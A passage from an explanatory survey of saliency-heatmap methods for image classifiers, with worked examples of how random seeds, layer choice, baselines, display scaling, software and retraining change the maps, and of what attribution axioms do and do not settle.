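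IteRPrimE (2025), a later method for finding the object that a phrase refers to, starts from a similar average, which the paper criticizes for treating every word as equally important. In "A dog on a white bed", the word "a" occurs twice, so it has twice as much influence on the averaged heatmap as "dog".

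## How much does a heatmap change when the settings change?

Wall and colleagues compared their maps of the terrier by eye. Other researchers have measured how much a heatmap changes when one setting is changed, mostly on convolutional networks. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) described their paper, *SAM*, as the first systematic study of the question. They used 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes, that four classifiers had all labelled correctly. Two were ordinary networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The other two were "robust" networks with the same architectures, whose training included images with small pixel changes designed to cause errors. This training makes a network's answers harder to disturb.

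For each photograph, Bansal and colleagues made a reference heatmap, changed one setting, made the heatmap again and measured how similar the two were. They used three measures. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the pixels from most to least important. Another correlation compares the edges in the two pictures. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical pictures. These are the average SSIM values:

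| What changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust GoogLeNet | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: random seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| SmoothGrad: 50 noisy copies against 100 to 800 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Meaningful Perturbation: random seed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Occlusion: 29-pixel square against 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Occlusion: 53-pixel square against 52 or 54 pixels | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

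The LIME row is the most awkward because there is no reason to prefer one random seed to another. Bansal and colleagues divided each image into 50 segments, which gives $2^{50}$ ways of switching segments on and off, about a million billion. LIME typically tries about a thousand of these, and a different seed gives a different thousand. The edge measure still stayed high because the segment outlines don't depend on the seed. Two LIME maps of the same photograph can therefore have the same layout but mark different segments as important.

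Meaningful Perturbation searches step by step for the smallest area that has to be blurred to wipe out the class score. The user chooses where the search starts, how strong the blur is and when to stop (by default, at step 300). On a photograph of a studio couch, the map for the ordinary ResNet looked stable at steps 209, 379 and 409, but noisy at steps 289, 309, 319 and 449. A stronger blur made the ordinary ResNet's maps more scattered and the robust ResNet's maps smoother, so more blur does not always give a cleaner map.

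Bansal and colleagues tested occlusion on a tennis ball placed on a blank 224×224-pixel image. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the coloured area grew with the occluding square, because a square $p$ pixels wide touches the ball from $19 + p - 1$ positions across. The area that can light up is therefore 23 pixels wide for a 5-pixel square and 71 pixels wide for a 53-pixel one. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels all gave blank maps, because the network still recognised what was left of the ball. A suitable square size depends on the size of the evidence, which is part of what the heatmap is supposed to show.

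A setting can also make two models look more alike than they are. Bansal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary ResNet with plain gradient maps of the robust one. As they raised the number of noisy copies from 0 to 800, the average similarity rose by a factor of up to 1.4. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, raised the similarity between the two networks from 0.24 to 0.38. Someone comparing these maps could conclude that the two networks rely on the same features, when much of the similarity comes from the smoothing or filtering.

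These results don't show how often a reader would draw a different conclusion. Two heatmaps can both cover the dog in an image and still have an SSIM of 0.6 because one is grainier. Bansal and colleagues concede that the SmoothGrad maps may look stable even though their individual pixels vary.

### What a dataset average leaves out

Pixels can change without making a heatmap better or worse, so Bansal and colleagues also scored the heatmaps. One score, the localisation error, measures how badly a heatmap locates the main object. With LIME on the ordinary ResNet, the mean error was 0.30. The error for each image also varied across random seeds, with an average standard deviation of 0.16, more than half the mean error.

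Changing the width of the occlusion square by one pixel, from 53 to 52 or 54, barely altered the heatmap but did affect the localisation error. For a single image, the error had a standard deviation of 0.09 on a mean of 0.35 for GoogLeNet, and 0.12 on a mean of 0.46 for ResNet, or about a quarter of the mean in both cases. The paper's text gives this as about 10% of the mean, which seems to be the standard deviation itself misread as a proportion.

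Papers that propose a heatmap method usually print one average over a whole dataset, and there the variation almost disappears. If the seed's effect on one image is independent of its effect on the next, the standard deviation of the average shrinks by the square root of the number of images:

$$\frac{0.16}{\sqrt{1735}} \approx 0.004$$

A new seed would change the average error of 0.30 by less than half a percentage point. The average is a fair summary of LIME on this dataset, but a radiologist with a single heatmap cannot tell from the average that another seed might have marked a different place.

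Other settings shift the scores of most images in the same direction, so their effect remains after averaging. For LIME, changing the number of segments moved the dataset average of one score 130 times as much as changing the seed. For Meaningful Perturbation, the number of steps moved it 74 times as much as the seed, and the blur radius about 17 times. The seed's effect cancels out in these averages, so the ratios do not prove that the seed is harmless.

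### Which layer of a convolutional network?

Grad-CAM requires a choice of layer, although Bansal and colleagues list it among the methods that in principle have no settings. The usual choice, the last convolutional layer, is a compromise. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between resolution and dependence on the class. For a 224×224-pixel image, a deep layer typically has a grid of 7×7 or 14×14 cells, while a shallow one may have 56×56, so one cell covers 32×32 pixels in the coarsest grid and 4×4 in the finest. The shallow layer could trace the border of a skin lesion, but it mostly responds to edges and textures, so its maps tend to be noisy and depend less on the class.

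Their remedy, RefineCAM, enlarges the maps from several layers to the size of the image and multiplies them. A pixel with 0.9 in the shallow map and 0.1 in the deep one gets 0.09, so only pixels that score well at every layer stay bright. Domeniconi and colleagues tested it with a composite quality score they designed. For shallow maps from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, RefineCAM raised the score from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet-18 but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on the transformer Swin-Tiny. The comparison always starts from the shallowest layer, so it doesn't show whether the refined maps beat ordinary Grad-CAM at the last layer, which most people would otherwise use.

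Choosing a different layer can change a test's result, even when the two layers are neighbours. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested whether heatmaps depend on the class they are meant to explain. For each image, they made heatmaps for the network's top two predicted classes, kept the hottest 5% of pixels in each, and measured the overlap. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below one half. At the last convolution of DenseNet-201, all six methods passed, including Grad-CAM and the new method, CASE. At norm5, the normalisation layer just after it, only CASE and Score-CAM passed. For the other four, the reported p-value went from below 0.0001 to 1.

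Williamson and colleagues attribute this to sparsity, since fewer than 20 channels were active on average at the last convolution, compared with roughly 1,050 at norm5. The architecture suggests a simpler reason. Each layer of a DenseNet adds a few channels to the stack it receives and passes the whole stack on. In the standard DenseNet-201, the last convolution adds 32 channels, and norm5 processes all 1,920. A Grad-CAM map from the last convolution, which is the layer the standard advice literally specifies, therefore ignores most of the classifier's input. The map may differ sharply between "terrier" and "poodle" and still be a poor explanation of why the network predicted "terrier".

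A network's top two guesses are often similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, and it may well use the same part of the photograph for both. A high overlap between their heatmaps therefore isn't always a fault.

Layers also confuse comparisons between methods. Grad-CAM usually starts from the last layer and Integrated Gradients from the pixels, so a contest between them is partly a contest between layers. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, proposed comparing methods at the same layer instead. They split the network into two parts,

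$$f(x) = f_{\text{explain}}\big(f_{\text{pre}}(x)\big)$$

and treat everything up to the chosen layer, $f_{\text{pre}}$, as preprocessing. Each method then has to explain only $f_{\text{explain}}$, with the output of $f_{\text{pre}}$ as its input. They did this at the input, at a middle layer and at the last layer that still has a grid. Their test images were grids of several photographs, each with a classifier of its own that the other photographs could not influence, so any colour on the wrong photograph was certainly an error. The follow-up, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), reports that apparent differences between some methods "vanish" once the layer is the same.

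For a ResNet, one can work out why. After the last convolutional layer, the network only averages each feature map over its $Z$ cells and takes a weighted sum:

$$y_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k \cdot \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient with respect to any cell of feature map $k$ is $w_k/Z$, whatever the image. Grad-CAM averages these identical gradients and gives cell $(i,j)$ the score

$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

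before ReLU. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same result, because the gradient is constant along the path. So does occlusion, if one sets all the channels of a single cell to zero and records the fall in the logit. At this layer, the three methods differ only in the ReLU. VGG-16 has several non-linear layers after its last convolution, so its methods need not agree there. Rao and colleagues also found that smoothing the maps from Integrated Gradients made them perform well, which suggests that some of the remaining differences between methods are a matter of graininess.

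This narrows the real choices somewhat, since two methods that agree exactly count as one choice. Researchers still have to choose a layer. A map from the last layer concerns only the last part of the network, while one from the pixels covers the whole network.

### Absent compared with what?

Integrated Gradients also depends on its baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) uses image classifiers as a case study and argues that every choice of baseline involves an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing. Even in a model with one pixel, the attribution depends on that assumption.

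Let $x$ be the brightness of the pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and suppose that the model looks for dark things:

$$F(x) = 5(1 - x)$$

The gradient is −5 everywhere, so Integrated Gradients gives the pixel a score of $(x - x')(-5)$, where $x'$ is its brightness in the baseline.

| Baseline | Score of a black pixel | Score of a white pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black ($x' = 0$) | 0 | −5 |
| Grey ($x' = 0.5$) | 2.5 | −2.5 |
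| White ($x' = 1$) | 5 | 0 |

The black pixel produces the model's highest possible output, but its attribution is zero under a black baseline. Each number in the table equals $F(x) - F(x')$, as completeness requires, so none of them is a mistake.

A blurred copy of the photograph is another common baseline. In the middle of a large black patch, the blurred value is still close to 0, so the score is too. At the edge of the patch, where the blur mixes in some of the bright surroundings, $x'$ might be 0.4 and the score 2. A blurred baseline therefore gives higher scores to edges and fine detail than to large plain areas. With a baseline of random noise, the black pixel scores 0.5 if the noise there is 0.1 and 4.5 if it is 0.9. Researchers have to average over many draws, so the number of draws becomes another setting.

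*Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) shows Integrated Gradients maps of one photograph with plain baselines ranging from black through grey to white. The heatmap changes considerably, even though none of these baselines contains useful information. This is a single example judged by eye, but the one-pixel model shows that the effect doesn't depend on a quirk of the network. It will occur wherever the evidence has the same colour as the baseline, such as black fur or a dark shadow on an X-ray with a black baseline, or snow with a white one.

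Even "a baseline of zero" can mean either a black image or a grey one. Many ImageNet classifiers subtract the dataset's average colour from each image before the first layer. In the red channel, that average is 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1. An array of zeros is therefore black if it is inserted before the subtraction and grey if it is inserted afterwards. In the one-pixel model, switching from the black baseline to the grey one would change the black pixel's score from 0 to about 2.4.

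### The same numbers in different colours

Up to this point the settings have changed the numbers. The next set of choices changes only the picture. Suppose that Grad-CAM produces these values for four cells in each of two photographs:

$$M_1 = (2,\ 1,\ 0.5,\ 0), \qquad M_2 = (0.002,\ 0.001,\ 0.0005,\ 0)$$

The usual display step is min-max scaling, which subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range:

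$$\tilde{M}_i = \frac{M_i - \min M}{\max M - \min M}$$

Both maps become $(1, 0.5, 0.25, 0)$, although their magnitudes differ by a factor of a thousand. A nearly constant map is distorted even more, because values of 5.000 and 5.001 become 0 and 1, the two ends of the colour scale.

In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, which uses heatmaps of barley grains, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) recommend dividing all the heatmaps in a set by one shared number, so that a weak map looks weak. They use the 99th percentile instead of the maximum so that the number doesn't depend on a few extreme pixels. If one pixel in a thousand scores 10 and the rest score at most 1, dividing by the maximum leaves the rest at or below a tenth of the scale. Clipping at the 99th percentile restores the detail but hides how extreme the top pixels were. A shared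 scale only makes sense within one method, because different methods produce values of very different sizes.

Worse, min-max scaling of signed scores can give a warm colour to a pixel that contributes nothing. Scores of −0.6, 0 and 0.2, for example, scale to 0, 0.75 and 1. Taking absolute values first avoids this but gives evidence against the class the same colour as evidence for it. SmoothGrad users sometimes square the values instead, which Alber shows changes the picture markedly. Scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 scale to 1, 0.33 and 0.11 as absolute values but to 1, 0.11 and 0.01 as squares, so the two weaker regions nearly disappear.

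Methods that work at the level of pixels also give a separate score to the red, green and blue values, and someone has to merge the three. Tětková and colleagues tried four ways. For a pixel with scores of −0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, they give:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | −0.2 |
| Maximum | 0.1 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.8 |
| Root mean square | 0.47 |

Taking the mean makes the pixel evidence against the class, taking the maximum makes it weak evidence in favour, and the other two rules drop the sign. Tětková and colleagues found no rule that worked best for every method, and they advise choosing one before comparing methods, based on what the heatmap is meant to show.

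A colour scale that brightens low values changes how a heatmap looks in roughly the same way as raising its values to a power below 1. Domeniconi and colleagues raised the values of a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8, which moves a pixel at 1% of the maximum to 56% and spreads a compact spot over much of the image. The order of the pixels stays the same, so quality scores that use only the order can't detect the change. One such score stayed at 0.71, while the composite score of Domeniconi and colleagues, which also takes magnitudes into account, fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

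Interpolation also changes how large a region appears. If one cell in a 7×7 grid has a score of 1 and its neighbours have 0, enlarging the grid without blending gives a sharp square 32 pixels wide. Bilinear interpolation gives a spot 64 pixels wide that is strongest in the middle and fades towards the edges.

These examples are calculations and individual figures. They show that a display step can change what a reader sees, but nobody in these studies asked readers what they concluded from the different versions.

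### One name, several programs

Two people can agree on all of these settings and still get different pictures, because software packages handle the remaining details differently. Bansal and colleagues made the segments for LIME with an algorithm called SLIC. Alber's example uses another algorithm, quickshift, with a kernel size of 4. Tětková and colleagues used quickshift with a kernel size of 25, after trying many alternatives on their grains. They show two clearly different LIME maps of one grain, made by changing only the segmentation.

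The problem is larger for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and uses a rule to divide it up at each layer. The user can choose a different rule for each type of layer. Tětková and colleagues tested three published combinations of rules. In their overall ranking of 14 methods on the task of detecting grains with damaged skin, one combination came first and another thirteenth. The ranking merges many quality scores and covers only one small network and a private collection of images, so it may not carry over to other data. But it shows that "LRP" alone doesn't adequately describe a method.

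LRP also depends on how the software divides the network into layers. A batch normalisation layer that follows a convolution only rescales and shifts the convolution's output, so a program can merge the two layers without changing any prediction. LRP then applies its rule to the merged layer instead of to each layer separately. Alber notes that different decompositions of a network can lead to different heatmaps for the same method. The plain gradient doesn't have this problem, because the chain rule gives the same answer however one divides the function.

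Published code doesn't always show exactly how a heatmap was computed. Alber's listing for Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients at 32 points along the path but never divides by 32. On the function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, where the correct score is 1, it returns 32. Scaling the heatmap for display removes the extra factor, so the error isn't visible in the picture. The listing for occlusion uses patches 8 pixels wide, which would take 784 evaluations, but the text gives 3,136, the number for 4-pixel patches. Bansal and colleagues define the plain gradient with the class probability in the body of their paper and with the logit in the appendix. These are careful papers about this kind of detail, which suggests that such slips are easy to make.

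### Training the same network again

All the variation so far concerns one fixed network. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, kept the method fixed and retrained the network. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, each from different random starting weights. The copies were about equally good, with accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image, they computed the mean heatmap $\mu$ over the 30 networks and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel, and divided the overall size of one by that of the other:

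$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert_2}{\lVert \sigma \rVert_2}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the difference between a typical network's map and the average map is as large as the average map itself. The researchers repeated the comparison with other architectures and methods, including SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the network's output among the pixels.

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
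|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

Only Grad-CAM scored above 1, and its score fell to 0.82 with VGG19 on another dataset, CIFAR-10. So for several methods, the part of the heatmap that changes between training runs is larger than the part that stays the same.

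But the ratio favours methods whose scores can't be negative. If every network produced static, with each pixel drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the mean would be 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.29, for a ratio of 1.7. Static centred on zero would have a ratio close to 0. Grad-CAM ends with a ReLU, which removes negative scores, while gradients can have either sign, so part of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from the formula. Woerl and colleagues did get a similar ranking with structural similarity, but only on four images. LIME's heatmaps also vary with its own random seed, even when the network stays the same, so unless the seed was fixed, some of that variation lowers LIME's ratio in the table.

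The order of the training images affects the heatmap, as do the starting weights. When Woerl and colleagues gave every network the same starting weights and varied only the image order, the ratio for plain gradients rose from 0.69 to 0.83, but the features still appeared in different places from map to map. Fixing the seed for the initial weights is therefore not enough to get the same heatmap from a retrained network.

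Two networks can produce different heatmaps without either heatmap being wrong, because networks with the same accuracy may have learned to recognise a golf ball by different features. Woerl and colleagues think that this accounts for part of the variation. They warn that it matters when people use a network to learn about the world, for instance to find out which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will respond to treatment. A heatmap may accurately show which features one network uses but still be a poor guide to which features predict the tumour's response.

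For that purpose, they recommend averaging the heatmaps of many networks. Averaging 30 of them reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5, which would raise a ratio of 0.59 to about 3.2. This requires 30 training runs, and the result no longer describes any network that someone might deploy. Averaging also can't remove influences that all 30 networks share, such as the architecture.

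Williamson and colleagues found more stability when they retrained DenseNet-201 five times on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Their six methods kept the same ranking in the class test each time. The two results are compatible because the ranking is based on averages over many images, so individual heatmaps can change a good deal without affecting it. Neither experiment covers vision transformers, and Woerl and colleagues used small images and picked their most striking examples by hand. It is harder to find out how much retraining would change a heatmap from a large modern network, since few groups can afford to train one 30 times.

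## Is one of the competing heatmaps the correct one?

People who use attribution methods at work often have to choose between conflicting results. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the 25, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought that raw scores from different methods couldn't be compared directly. Instead, they looked at whether the methods agreed on the most important features, on the order of those features, and on whether each feature counted for or against the prediction.

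Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

If one heatmap ranks the regions of a photograph as head, ear, ball, grass and another as ear, head, ball, sky, they share three of four regions, which gives a score of 0.75. Rank agreement counts a shared region only if it has the same position in both lists. Only the ball does here, so the score is 0.25. Sign agreement counts a shared region only if its attributions have the same sign in both heatmaps, and signed rank agreement requires the same sign and the same position. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement compare the order of the regions the user selects.

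The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. The samples are small, and the interviewees' examples were about loans. The measures are also rather strict for pixels, because a heatmap shifted slightly can lose much of its top-$k$ overlap while still covering the same dog.

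Later studies found similar disagreement in images, but their findings don't settle which heatmap to believe. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which concerns flood detection from radar images, notes that disagreement also arises within a single method when the settings change. Calm water looks dark on radar, so a black patch meant to remove information may look like a flood. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a study by Arun and colleagues in which chest X-ray heatmaps were poorly reproducible across network architectures. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) traces some misreadings to the display and the baseline.

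### What the axioms settle

One hope is to prove that only a single method has the properties that any reasonable heatmap should have. The best-known result of this kind concerns the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among $n$ players. Let $v(S)$ be what a group $S$ earns on its own. Player $i$ receives

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(S_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(S_\pi)\big]$$

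where $\pi$ runs over all orders in which the players could arrive and $S_\pi$ is the group that arrives before $i$. This is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: interchangeable players get equal shares.
- Linearity: the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares.

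In a heatmap, the players are pixels or regions, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only those in $S$ are present. But a network can't process a photograph with holes in it, so researchers have to choose what fills them. The theorem takes $v$ as given and doesn't cover that choice. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that researchers have made this choice in several ways, with very different results. The uniqueness theorem in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) likewise applies only once the rule for switching features off is fixed.

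Suppose a classifier's score for "bicycle" is $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ is the evidence for a front wheel and $x_2$ is the evidence for a rear wheel. In one photograph, the front wheel is clear and the rear wheel is half hidden, so $x_1 = 5$, $x_2 = 1$, and the score is 1.

| Method | Front wheel | Rear wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, absent wheel set to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
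| Shapley value, absent wheel left out of the minimum | 2.5 | −1.5 |

Integrated Gradients gives the rear wheel all the credit because that wheel's evidence is the smaller number all along the straight path. If an absent wheel counts as 0, either wheel alone gives 0, so whichever is added second adds 1, and each wheel averages 0.5. If an absent wheel is instead left out of the minimum, the front wheel alone gives 5, and adding the rear wheel lowers that to 1. Each row adds up to 1, as efficiency requires. It is easy to change the meaning of "absent" by mistake. Sundararajan and Najmi use the same function as an example and print the last row for the version they call Baseline Shapley, but their own definition sets absent features to their baseline values, which gives 0.5 and 0.5.

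They also prove uniqueness results for Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients. Both methods satisfy dummy, symmetry, linearity and a requirement that changing a feature's units does not change its score. Adding demand monotonicity leaves only Baseline Shapley. This axiom states that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature must not lower its score. Adding proportionality instead leaves only Integrated Gradients. Proportionality means that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the features' values. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at the same point, Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. Both axioms sound reasonable, and choosing between them amounts to choosing a path.

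Neither result determines the baseline, which the user chooses. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that classify handwritten digits identically, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Integrated Gradients produced different maps for the two networks when the baseline was all zeros, but matching maps when it was a black image.

One way to avoid choosing a baseline is to average over realistic replacements for the missing features, given the features that remain. This can break the dummy axiom, which says that an input the model never uses should get no credit. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a model $f = y^2$ that never uses its other input, $x$. In their data, $(x, y)$ is almost always $(1, 1)$ or $(1, 2)$, with a rare case at $(5, 5)$. In that rare case, knowing that $x = 5$ reveals that $y = 5$, so the two inputs get equal credit,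 at 11.25 each. Similarly, the source tag on a photograph could get a high score even if a horse classifier ignored it, because the tag makes a horse likely. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) reviews several ways of replacing missing features and concludes that none is more broadly applicable than the others. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the choice between explaining a model's probability, log-odds or yes-or-no decision could also change the sign of a feature's score and which feature ranked first.

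In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. For a smooth model, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and a version of the dummy axiom must give the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that depends on how curved the model is. Their bound on the remainder grows with the number of inputs, which is 150,528 for a 224×224 colour photograph, so it is too loose to tell us much about most real networks. They propose keeping only linearity and first assigning scores to simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, which can be combined to build any continuous model. Different scores for these functions lead to different existing methods, so researchers still have to choose which scores to use.

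### Grad-CAM as a division of credit

Cai applies the Shapley value to Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, its cell-by-cell relative. The players are the positions in the chosen layer's grid, and removing a player sets every channel at that position to zero. Cai then replaces the network after that layer with its first-order approximation, a straight-line extrapolation from the current activations. The Shapley value of position $j$ becomes

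$$\phi_j = \sum_k \frac{\partial U}{\partial A^k_j}\, A^k_j$$

where $U$ is the score being explained. This is HiResCAM before its ReLU. Grad-CAM averages the gradients first, so in general it loses the Shapley interpretation, except at a layer that feeds straight into an averaging layer.

This result depends heavily on the approximation. Suppose that the logit is the product of two activations, both equal to 1, because the network responds only to an ear and a muzzle together. Removing either one brings the logit to 0, so the exact Shapley values are 0.5 each. The formula gives 1 each, which adds up to twice the logit and violates efficiency. Cai bases a new method, ShapleyCAM, on a second-order approximation, which would get this example right. The user still has to choose the layer and $U$, and Cai proposes a new $U$ because he sees problems with both logits and probabilities.

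### A map that adds up to the prediction

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) relies on a different principle, conservation: the scores in every layer should add up to the output being explained. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, proposed a version that they say works across families of vision transformers. Newer models rearrange attention in many ways, from Swin's windows to EfficientViT, which replaces softmax with a cheaper product. Previously, each new design needed new propagation rules. Nishankar and colleagues break all these designs down into four kinds of operation, with one rule for each:

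1. A linear map divides an output's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions.
2. In a product of two quantities that both depend on the image, such as attention weights and values, the rule treats one as fixed and passes all the relevance to the other.
3. For a normalisation or gate, the rule treats the divisor or gate as a constant.
4. When the network only rearranges numbers, the relevance moves with them.

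Each rule preserves the total, so any sequence of rules does too, apart from small terms for biases and numerical stability. To apply the rules to a new model, a programmer only has to label its modules.

Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with 14 other methods on two CNNs and eight transformers, using the pointing game, which counts how often a heatmap's highest pixel falls on the object. Of the methods not introduced above, VarGrad takes the variance over noisy copies instead of the mean, GradientSHAP averages gradients over random baselines, RISE combines many random masks, Attention Rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, and AttnLRP is an earlier version of LRP for transformers. The last three columns summarise each method's scores on the transformers.

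| Method | ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97, 0.95 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Attention Rollout (two models) | not run | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Attention with gradients (two models) | not run | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Plain gradient | 0.82, 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Gradient times input | 0.86, 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
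| Integrated Gradients | 0.92, 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97, 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| VarGrad | 0.98, 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.92, 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Occlusion | 0.95, 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| RISE | 0.82, 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| LIME | 0.94, 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| AttnLRP | not run | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| HiLRP | not run | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

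HiLRP has the highest mean, but each score is based on 100 images, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence that one method is better. The paper's text also says that HiLRP has the smallest spread and does worst on MobileViT-v2. In the paper's own table, LIME varies much less, and HiLRP does worst on the ordinary ViT-B, where eight of the other methods scored higher. The test is also easy, because the objects are large and central enough for a fixed blob in the middle of every picture to score very well.

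The pointing game also can't detect failures of conservation. When Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to five of the newer transformers without adding rules, the scores added up to zero on four of them and to about three times the logit on the fifth. The heatmaps still pointed at the object in 80% to 98% of the images. HiLRP's pixel scores add up to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the logit on these models, instead of the full logit, because the rules at the first layers conserve the total only approximately.

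Even exact conservation wouldn't determine a single map. HiLRP has a free parameter, $\gamma$, that gives extra weight to positive contributions. If an output of 2 is the sum of contributions of 3 and −1, the inputs score 3 and −1 with $\gamma = 0$, about 2.73 and −0.73 with the default of 0.25, and 2.4 and −0.4 with $\gamma = 1$. The total is always 2, but the evidence against the class shrinks as $\gamma$ increases. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine $\gamma$. The rule for attention is also a choice. It holds the attention weights fixed, so a patch gets no credit for influencing them.

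### Two right answers about one bicycle

Perhaps no single map is correct, because different maps measure different things. The half-hidden bicycle has at least two good maps. The plain gradient measures how much the score would rise if the evidence for a wheel became slightly stronger. It gives the front wheel 0 and the rear wheel 1. Occlusion measures how much the score would fall if a wheel disappeared and everything else stayed the same. It gives both wheels 1, because covering either one lowers the score to 0.

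A photographer who wants the classifier to be more confident that a photo shows a bicycle should use the gradient map and get a better view of the rear wheel. An engineer who wants to know whether the classifier can still recognize the bicycle without its front wheel needs the occlusion map. The two maps give different values for the front wheel, but neither is wrong. The gradient map's value of 0 does not mean that the classifier ignores the front wheel.

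Sarpong and Commey (2026) defend a general version of this view in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They classify methods by five choices: how to define an absent feature, what to compare the input with, which path to follow, which altered inputs to sample, and what to conserve. They argue that the question of which of two maps is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. Disagreement between maps is informative only when the methods share the relevant choices.

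This position is the most convincing one for maps that answer a question, but it doesn't apply to every map. As shown earlier, a heatmap from the last block of a ViT can combine [CLS] weights with patch tokens that no longer affect the logit. Such a map doesn't answer any obvious question about the prediction. And if two programs are meant to compute occlusion with the same square and filling but produce different maps, at least one has a bug.

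### Questions the scores can't answer

A well-defined score may still be useless for the question someone wants it to answer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove this for methods that are both complete and linear in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024). A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from baseline to image. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

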